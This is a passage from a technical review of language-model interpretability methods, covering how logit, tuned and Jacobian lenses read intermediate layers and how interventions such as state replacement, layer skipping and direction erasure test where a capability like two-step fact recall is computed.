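| N400, UCL corpus | Logit lens | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
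| N400, UCL corpus | Tuned lens | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

In most datasets, earlier layers best fit how long people looked at a word and how fast they pressed a button to see the next one. Later layers best fit the slower responses in the Maze task, in which people choose between two possible continuations. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to quick, shallow processing and later ones to slower, fuller processing. Their results also revise the earlier finding that larger models fit human reading worse, which was based only on the last layer.

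A layer can predict reading times well even if it predicts the next word badly, because large models predict many words better than people do. For example, a reader may slow down at a name to which the full model assigns a high probability. A layer whose readout assigns the name a low probability will fit that reading time better.

More caution is needed with the N400 rows, which concern a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. On the UCL data, the first fifth of the network fits the N400 best with the logit lens, and the last fifth fits it best with the tuned lens. Both readouts use the same states, so the very high early value probably depends on errors the logit lens introduces. For instance, it systematically gives frequent tokens too little probability in early layers, and adding word frequency to the regression as a linear term may not fully remove this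 effect. Someone using only the logit lens could have concluded that the N400 matches the earliest layers.

### How the onset layer moves

An onset layer is the first layer at which a score passes some threshold, so it reduces a curve of scores to one number. Rana sets the threshold halfway between chance and the score's peak and determines the layer from the training questions. The next table uses invented accuracies for a four-choice task, where chance is 25%.

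| Readout | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 25% | 27% | 35% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Fitted lens | 31% | 45% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Among these layers, a threshold of five points above chance puts the onset at layer 20 with the logit lens and layer 12 with the fitted lens. Rana's halfway rule puts it at layers 24 and 20, respectively, and a fixed threshold of 75% puts it at layers 28 and 24. The onset for the same model and task could therefore be as early as layer 12 or as late as layer 28, depending on the threshold and the lens.

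The choice of threshold matters less when the curve is steep. In Llama 3.1 8B, readability first reaches any threshold between 32% and 71% at layer 15. But it reaches 30% by layer 14 at the latest, and 90% only after layer 15.

The BoolQ measurements in *Surrogate Fidelity* show that two reasonable criteria can pick out very different layers on real data. The logit-lens scores for "true" and "false" hardly separated questions by their correct answer until around the middle of the network. The full distribution over the vocabulary did not come within 0.1 nats of the final one until the last one to three layers.

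An onset computed from an average can also hide what happens on individual questions. Suppose each of 100 questions becomes readable at a single layer, with five new ones at each layer from 10 to 29. The average rises by five points per layer, although no question improved gradually. An answer can also become readable and then be lost again, as happened to the correct labels in *In-Context Fixation*. The first layer above the threshold then differs from the layer after which the score stays above it, so anyone reporting an onset has to state which layer they mean.

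In an exploratory check on 100 held-out BoolQ prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* found that switching between the tuned lens and the logit lens had little apparent effect on the results. At each relative depth, it measured how closely different models agreed on the balance between "true" and "false", and on how that balance changed when one sentence was removed from the prompt. The check used a single random seed and only some of the layers.

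The choice of score may explain much of this. The agreement measure is a squared correlation, which doesn't change when a lens adds the same constant to every question's score. Much of what a tuned lens contributes in early layers is a constant vector, so its effect on agreement would largely cancel out. But a constant can change accuracy. If the balance is +1 on questions whose answer is "true" and −1 on the others, the readout is correct on every question. Adding 3 to both gives +4 and +2, so the readout is "true" every time. On an equal mix of questions, accuracy drops to 50% while the correlation stays the same. A lens that doesn't affect agreement between models could therefore still greatly shift an onset layer based on accuracy.

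## Testing by intervention where a capability is computed

An onset layer is the first layer at which a readout shows an answer. The claim that the model computes the answer there is separate and needs its own test, in which researchers change something inside the model during a run and measure the effect on the output.

### Four claims about one answer

Gurnee and colleagues use the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model that answers in two steps first identifies a spider, which the prompt never names, and then recalls how many legs spiders have. In an invented 32-layer model, "spider" might have this history:

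| Claim about "spider" | Where it holds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | Layers 8 to 12, at the word "webs" | Without these layers' updates, the model can't identify the animal |
| Present | From layer 12 at "webs", from layer 14 at the last position | A classifier can tell from the state which animal the prompt describes |
| Used | Layers 16 to 18, at the last position | Changing the animal just before these layers changes the number of legs |
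| Readable | From layer 20, at the last position | The logit lens ranks "spider" near the top |

In this example, the word "spider" becomes readable only after the model has finished using it. A tuned lens could instead make it readable as early as layer 6, before the model has identified the animal.

Whether information is present at a layer depends on the standard used. The words "spins webs" already determine the animal, so in a loose sense the information that it is a spider is present from the start. A stricter standard requires that a linear classifier can identify the animal from the layer's activations for descriptions it wasn't trained on. The animal is then computed in the layers that turn the description into a form that meets this standard and that later layers can use.

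### Three interventions

Each test compares a normal run with a changed one.

| Test | Input | Changed run | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| State replacement | Two prompts with different answers | The first prompt, with one state taken from the second | Shift from the first answer towards the second |
| Layer skipping | Prompts that need the capability, and similar ones that don't | The same prompts without one layer's update | Loss or accuracy on the answer, for each set |
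| Direction erasure | Prompts that need the concept | The same prompts, with the state's component along one direction set to its average | KL divergence, or the change in the answer's probability |

### Replacing states

Pair the spider prompt with "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", for which the answer is 6. Run the honey prompt and store its states. Then run the spider prompt, overwrite the state at one layer and position with the stored one, and let the later layers continue. If d is the logit of "6" minus the logit of "8", the effect is

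effect = (d_changed − d_spider) / (d_honey − d_spider)

If d is −4 on the spider prompt, 5 on the honey prompt and 3.2 after the replacement, the effect is (3.2 − (−4)) / (5 − (−4)) = 7.2 / 9 = 0.8. Replacing the state with one from another spider prompt should have almost no effect. This control measures how much the replacement itself disturbs the model.

A large effect doesn't show that the replaced state already contained the animal. Overwriting the embedding of "webs" with that of "honey" is the same as editing the prompt to "spins honey", which would probably also produce "6". No layer has computed the animal at that point, so the later layers compute it from the new word.

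One way around this is to average many states instead of using a single one. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly. To change the intermediate value 21, they averaged the states from many prompts in which that value was some other number, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the stream at one layer. Most other features of the prompts cancel out.

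Changing the sum, 21, altered the answer when the change was made around 71% of the way through the network, but had no effect much earlier or later. The effective depth was around 79% for the product, 42, and the last few layers for the final answer. The Jacobian lens first ranked each value at the top at these same depths. A change made too early may fail because later layers still compute 21 from the operands, and one made too late fails because the multiplication has already happened. The effective depth therefore shows when the model uses the sum, which it could have computed at any earlier layer.

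A replaced state can also be unnatural, since it comes from a run whose other positions held different information. The model may then respond out of proportion to the change. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by mixing the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly between the two countries as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. An intervention just below the threshold could fail where a slightly stronger one would succeed, so a null result at a single strength is weak evidence.

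### Skipping layers

To measure how skipping layer s affects a later layer l, Csordás and colleagues compare the later layer's update in the two runs:

change = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is the normal update and ū(l) is the update after the skip. The measure takes the largest value over all positions and prompts because some late layers may matter only rarely, but this means one unusual token can determine the result. The measure also covers everything the layer writes, so a large change doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Testing that requires measuring the output as well.

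When Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones, models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Intervening on the first layer did far more damage. They regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, and without it the later layers receive states unlike any that occurred in training. Every capability then suffers, so the damage doesn't show where any particular one is computed. Intervention tests should therefore always compare prompts that need the capability with similar prompts that don't.

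Lad and colleagues deleted the whole update, including the average that later layers may rely on. Replacing the update with its average over many texts removes only the part that varies from text to text.

Later layers can compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Lad and colleagues suggest that models survive the loss of middle layers because several layers do overlapping work, or because later layers repair earlier errors. Suppose layer 10 adds 5 to the right answer's logit, and layer 14 adds the same 5 only if the answer isn't yet in the residual stream. Removing layer 10 would then leave that logit unchanged, even though layer 10 supplies the 5 in the intact model.

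| Skipped | Layer 10 adds | Layer 14 adds | Change in the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 10 | – | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 14 | 5 | – | 0 |
| Both | – | – | −5 |

Skipping both layers reveals their redundancy, whereas skipping either one alone would suggest that it doesn't matter. One can also remove layer 10's update while holding every later update at its value from the normal run. The answer's logit then falls by 5, which is layer 10's direct contribution. The difference between this drop and the drop from an ordinary skip is the amount that later layers made up.

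Csordás and colleagues use a related method to find layers that build directly on one another. They subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, without letting the change pass through the layers in between. In Llama 3.1 70B, the pairs of layers with strong direct effects were sometimes far apart.

### Erasing directions

Erasing a direction is more selective than skipping a layer. For a direction v of length 1, with m the average of v · h over a dataset, the changed state is

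h′ = h − (v · h − m) · v

All states then have the same component along v, and their components orthogonal to v are unchanged. The control should change the state by a similar amount along an unrelated direction, because a large enough change in any direction can harm performance.

The result of an intervention can depend on what the model is asked to do. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre to imply France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and suppressed the direction for "France" in one of two bands of layers. Suppressing it between 75% and 92% of the way through the model made "France" a less likely answer in both tasks. Suppressing it between 38% and 54% barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France"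 when it was supposed to avoid it. Suppressing another country's direction by the same amount had a clearly smaller effect. Someone who had tested only naming would have concluded that the model didn't use the earlier representation.

Erasing a concept can leave the output unchanged if other directions carry the same information or if later layers restore the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested the second possibility on 90 two-step questions. They built a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept from average states, then split it into a part that a few Jacobian-lens vectors could express and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer to match the new concept on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's Jacobian-lens coordinates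 at their normal values throughout the run. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore depended on later layers rewriting the concept in the form that the Jacobian lens reads.

### Does the model use what a lens uses?

A lens can make good predictions from features that play no part in the model's own computation. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues introduced causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to a lens and then erases them in the model. The influence of a direction v on a function f is

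σ(v; f) = average of KL( f(h) ‖ f(h′) )

where h′ is the state after erasing v. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let f be the tuned lens at one layer, and search for the direction with the greatest influence on its output.
2. Search for the next most influential direction at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Erase each direction in the model's own state at that layer, at all positions, and run the remaining layers.
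4. Compare each direction's influence on the lens with its influence on the model's final output.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, since even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

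This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on features the model ignores, at least at a layer three quarters of the way through a small model. But part of the correlation may come from how much the states vary along each direction. Erasing a direction along which they vary widely changes the state a lot, which would disturb almost any function of it. The test also used general text, so it can't show which directions matter for a particular capability.

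Two outputs can change by the same amount in different directions, so Belrose and colleagues also measured stimulus-response alignment, which compares the directions of the changes. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from another randomly chosen text, one token position at a time. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's. The score is the cosine similarity between the two, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability.

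If the stimulus raises "dog" by 1 nat relative to the average and lowers "cat" by 1, and the response raises "dog" and lowers "cat" by half a nat, the alignment is 1, the highest possible score. A lens can therefore score high and still be wrong about the size of an effect. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

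### Swaps with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token at each layer, which makes it possible to exchange two concepts directly. Put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which gives the state's coordinates along the two directions. The swap is

c = V⁺ · h  
h′ = h + V · (swapped c − c)

Swapping coordinates of 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" gives 1 for "spider" and 6 for "ant". When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap on the spider prompt, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and 70% with Opus 4.5.

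The lens is made from derivatives of the final state, so pushing the state towards "ant" should make the model more likely to say "ant". The model instead gives the number of legs an ant has, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers look up a fact about the swapped-in animal.

However, the "ant" direction might already contain some of "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate with direct swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate's direction had contained the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier. But the main success rates don't show where the computation happens, because those swaps covered every position and a whole band of layers.

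The swaps work much better for some concepts than for others. In 192 trials, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in prompts that asked for simple facts about them. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the directions the lens finds, or it represents them differently from the tokens that name them. The model may therefore still use a concept even when swapping it fails.

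Two other experiments show that what the lens can read and what the model uses can differ in either direction. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the question asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so it didn't depend on the word for that task even though the lens could read it.

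In the second experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires it to count characters. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had evidently placed the line breaks using a count that barely appeared in the lens.

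The choice of lens also affects which directions look important. On two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate answer changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. Yet the tuned lens predicts the final output best at every depth, so a lens with low perplexity may still be a poor guide to the directions a model computes with.

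### The dispute over where facts are

The best-known attempt to locate a capability by intervention concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of state replacement. They ran a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" normally, then again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which made the model much less likely to predict "Paris". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one state from the normal run, and measured how much the probability of "Paris" recovered.

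Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, especially through the feedforward networks. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks store facts. They supported this by changing the weights of one such layer so that the model gave a new answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They found almost no relationship between the tracing results for a layer and the success of edits there. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing showed little effect, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. They also tried several other kinds of edit, and success was related to tracing for only one of them.

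The two findings are compatible because tracing identifies which states carry the fact in the unedited model, while editing tests where a change in the weights can override it. Suppose layers 8 to 12 together give "Paris" a lead of 5 logits over "Rome". An edit at layer 4 that adds 9 logits to "Rome" whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower would change the answer, even though layer 4 never stored the fact.

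Hase and colleagues' result removes one of the main arguments for tracing without refuting it, because a successful edit at the traced layer is weak confirmation if edits elsewhere work just as well. For the same reason, it weakens the support that Lad and colleagues draw from editing studies for the idea that middle layers store facts. Tracing is also limited because the state after layer 15 includes every earlier update. Restoring that state shows that the later layers can recover the fact from it, but doesn't show that layer 15 added it.

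More recent studies of how models combine facts or steps have produced results that seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one position in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find how deep into the network the answer still depended on each token. In an arithmetic problem, the answer depended on all the tokens until about the middle of the network, and tokens for later steps didn't matter any deeper than the others. The researchers took this as evidence that the model wasn't using the results of earlier steps to compute later ones. But Gurnee and colleagues found that in Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of a sum took effect one after another.

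Both could be right even for the same model. If attention has brought all the numbers to the last position by the middle of the network, erasing them at their original positions in later layers has no effect, and the last position can still work through the steps in order. This may not be the whole explanation, because when Gurnee and colleagues traced the connections in Sonnet 4.5 for the same sum, the position of the final "7" still contributed strongly to the answer in late layers. The models also differ greatly, and the evidence for ordered steps comes from a few arithmetic prompts.

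### How far a capability spreads

Many capabilities probably have no single location. Models usually keep their top prediction after losing a middle layer. Csordás and colleagues note that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much loss on MMLU, although performance on mathematics fell. If one layer were solely responsible for answering exam questions, removing half the layers would likely remove it.

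Information about the next token is also spread over many neurons. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" from the activity of neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens. Groups of promoting neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. Lad and colleagues didn't remove the neurons, so these results don't show whether the model needs them.

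Even a short calculation can involve different kinds of processing, so a single layer for "arithmetic" would be a poor description of Sonnet 4.5. In the sum that Gurnee and colleagues traced, the model appeared to combine "multiply" and "2" into the single concept "doubled". Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, as it should. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition happened in a form the lens doesn't capture.

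Narrower steps can still happen at a fairly definite depth. In Opus 4.5, changing the 21 worked only around one point in the network. A claim about where something is computed is therefore easier to test if it concerns one step, such as identifying an animal from its description, at a stated position in the prompt.

### Testing a location claim

Suppose someone applies the logit lens to the invented 32-layer model, finds that "spider" becomes readable at layer 20, and claims that the model identifies the animal there. The data below are also invented.

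The experiment should be designed in advance. It uses ten animals, chosen because the model usually answers simple questions about them correctly when the question names the animal. Several hundred new questions cover the animals' legs, wings or diet, describing each animal without naming it. Half of the descriptions are used to choose layers and fit classifiers, and the other half are reserved for the final test. Everything is measured at two positions, the last word of the description and the last token of the prompt.

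To compare reading with replacement, we can train a linear classifier to identify the animal at the end of the description. For each pair of animals, we compute the average difference between their states at each layer, then add it to the state at one layer and position. We score the effect from 0 to 1 with the formula for state replacement.

| Layer | Logit lens, last position | Classifier, end of description | Replacement effect, end of description | Replacement effect, last position |
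|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 2% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 3% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 6% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 71% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 68% | 88% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

By layer 12, the model represents the animal at the end of the description, and changing it there changes the answer. By layer 16, the same change works only at the last position, so attention has already copied the information there. At layer 20, where the logit lens first shows the animal, changing it has almost no effect at either position because the model has already used it.

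One test removes the layers that might compute the capability. It replaces each layer's update at the end of the description with that update's average over all ten animals. It then does the same on questions that name the animal directly, which don't need the identification step.

| Layers whose updates become average | Accuracy with a description | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
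| 4 to 7 | 80% | 84% |
| 8 to 12 | 24% | 91% |
| 13 to 17 | 88% | 92% |
| 18 to 22 | 91% | 94% |

Removing layers 4 to 7 lowers accuracy about equally on both kinds of question, which points to general damage. Removing layers 8 to 12 lowers accuracy almost only on the questions with a description. Removing layers 18 to 22 at this position has little effect, but the claim about layer 20 came from the last position, so the test needs to be repeated there. If accuracy with a description stays at 90%, no layer in that range is needed to identify the animal at either position.

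If removing any one of layers 8 to 12 lowers accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but removing all five lowers it by 68, the layers share the computation or compensate for one another. Adding the right animal's average activation difference from the other animals back at layer 12, with all five layers still removed, tests whether the removal also caused general damage. If accuracy returns to 85%, the missing information about the animal explains most of the loss. If it stays near 24%, the removal probably damaged something else needed to answer the question.

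Repeating the experiment on the reserved descriptions, with the same layers and the same strength of each change, tests whether the pattern holds. If it does, the data would support the claim that layers 8 to 12 identify the animal at the end of the description, and would show that the model uses this information at the last position before layer 20. If the pattern appears only for spiders, or only for descriptions ending in a particular word, the claim must be limited to those cases.
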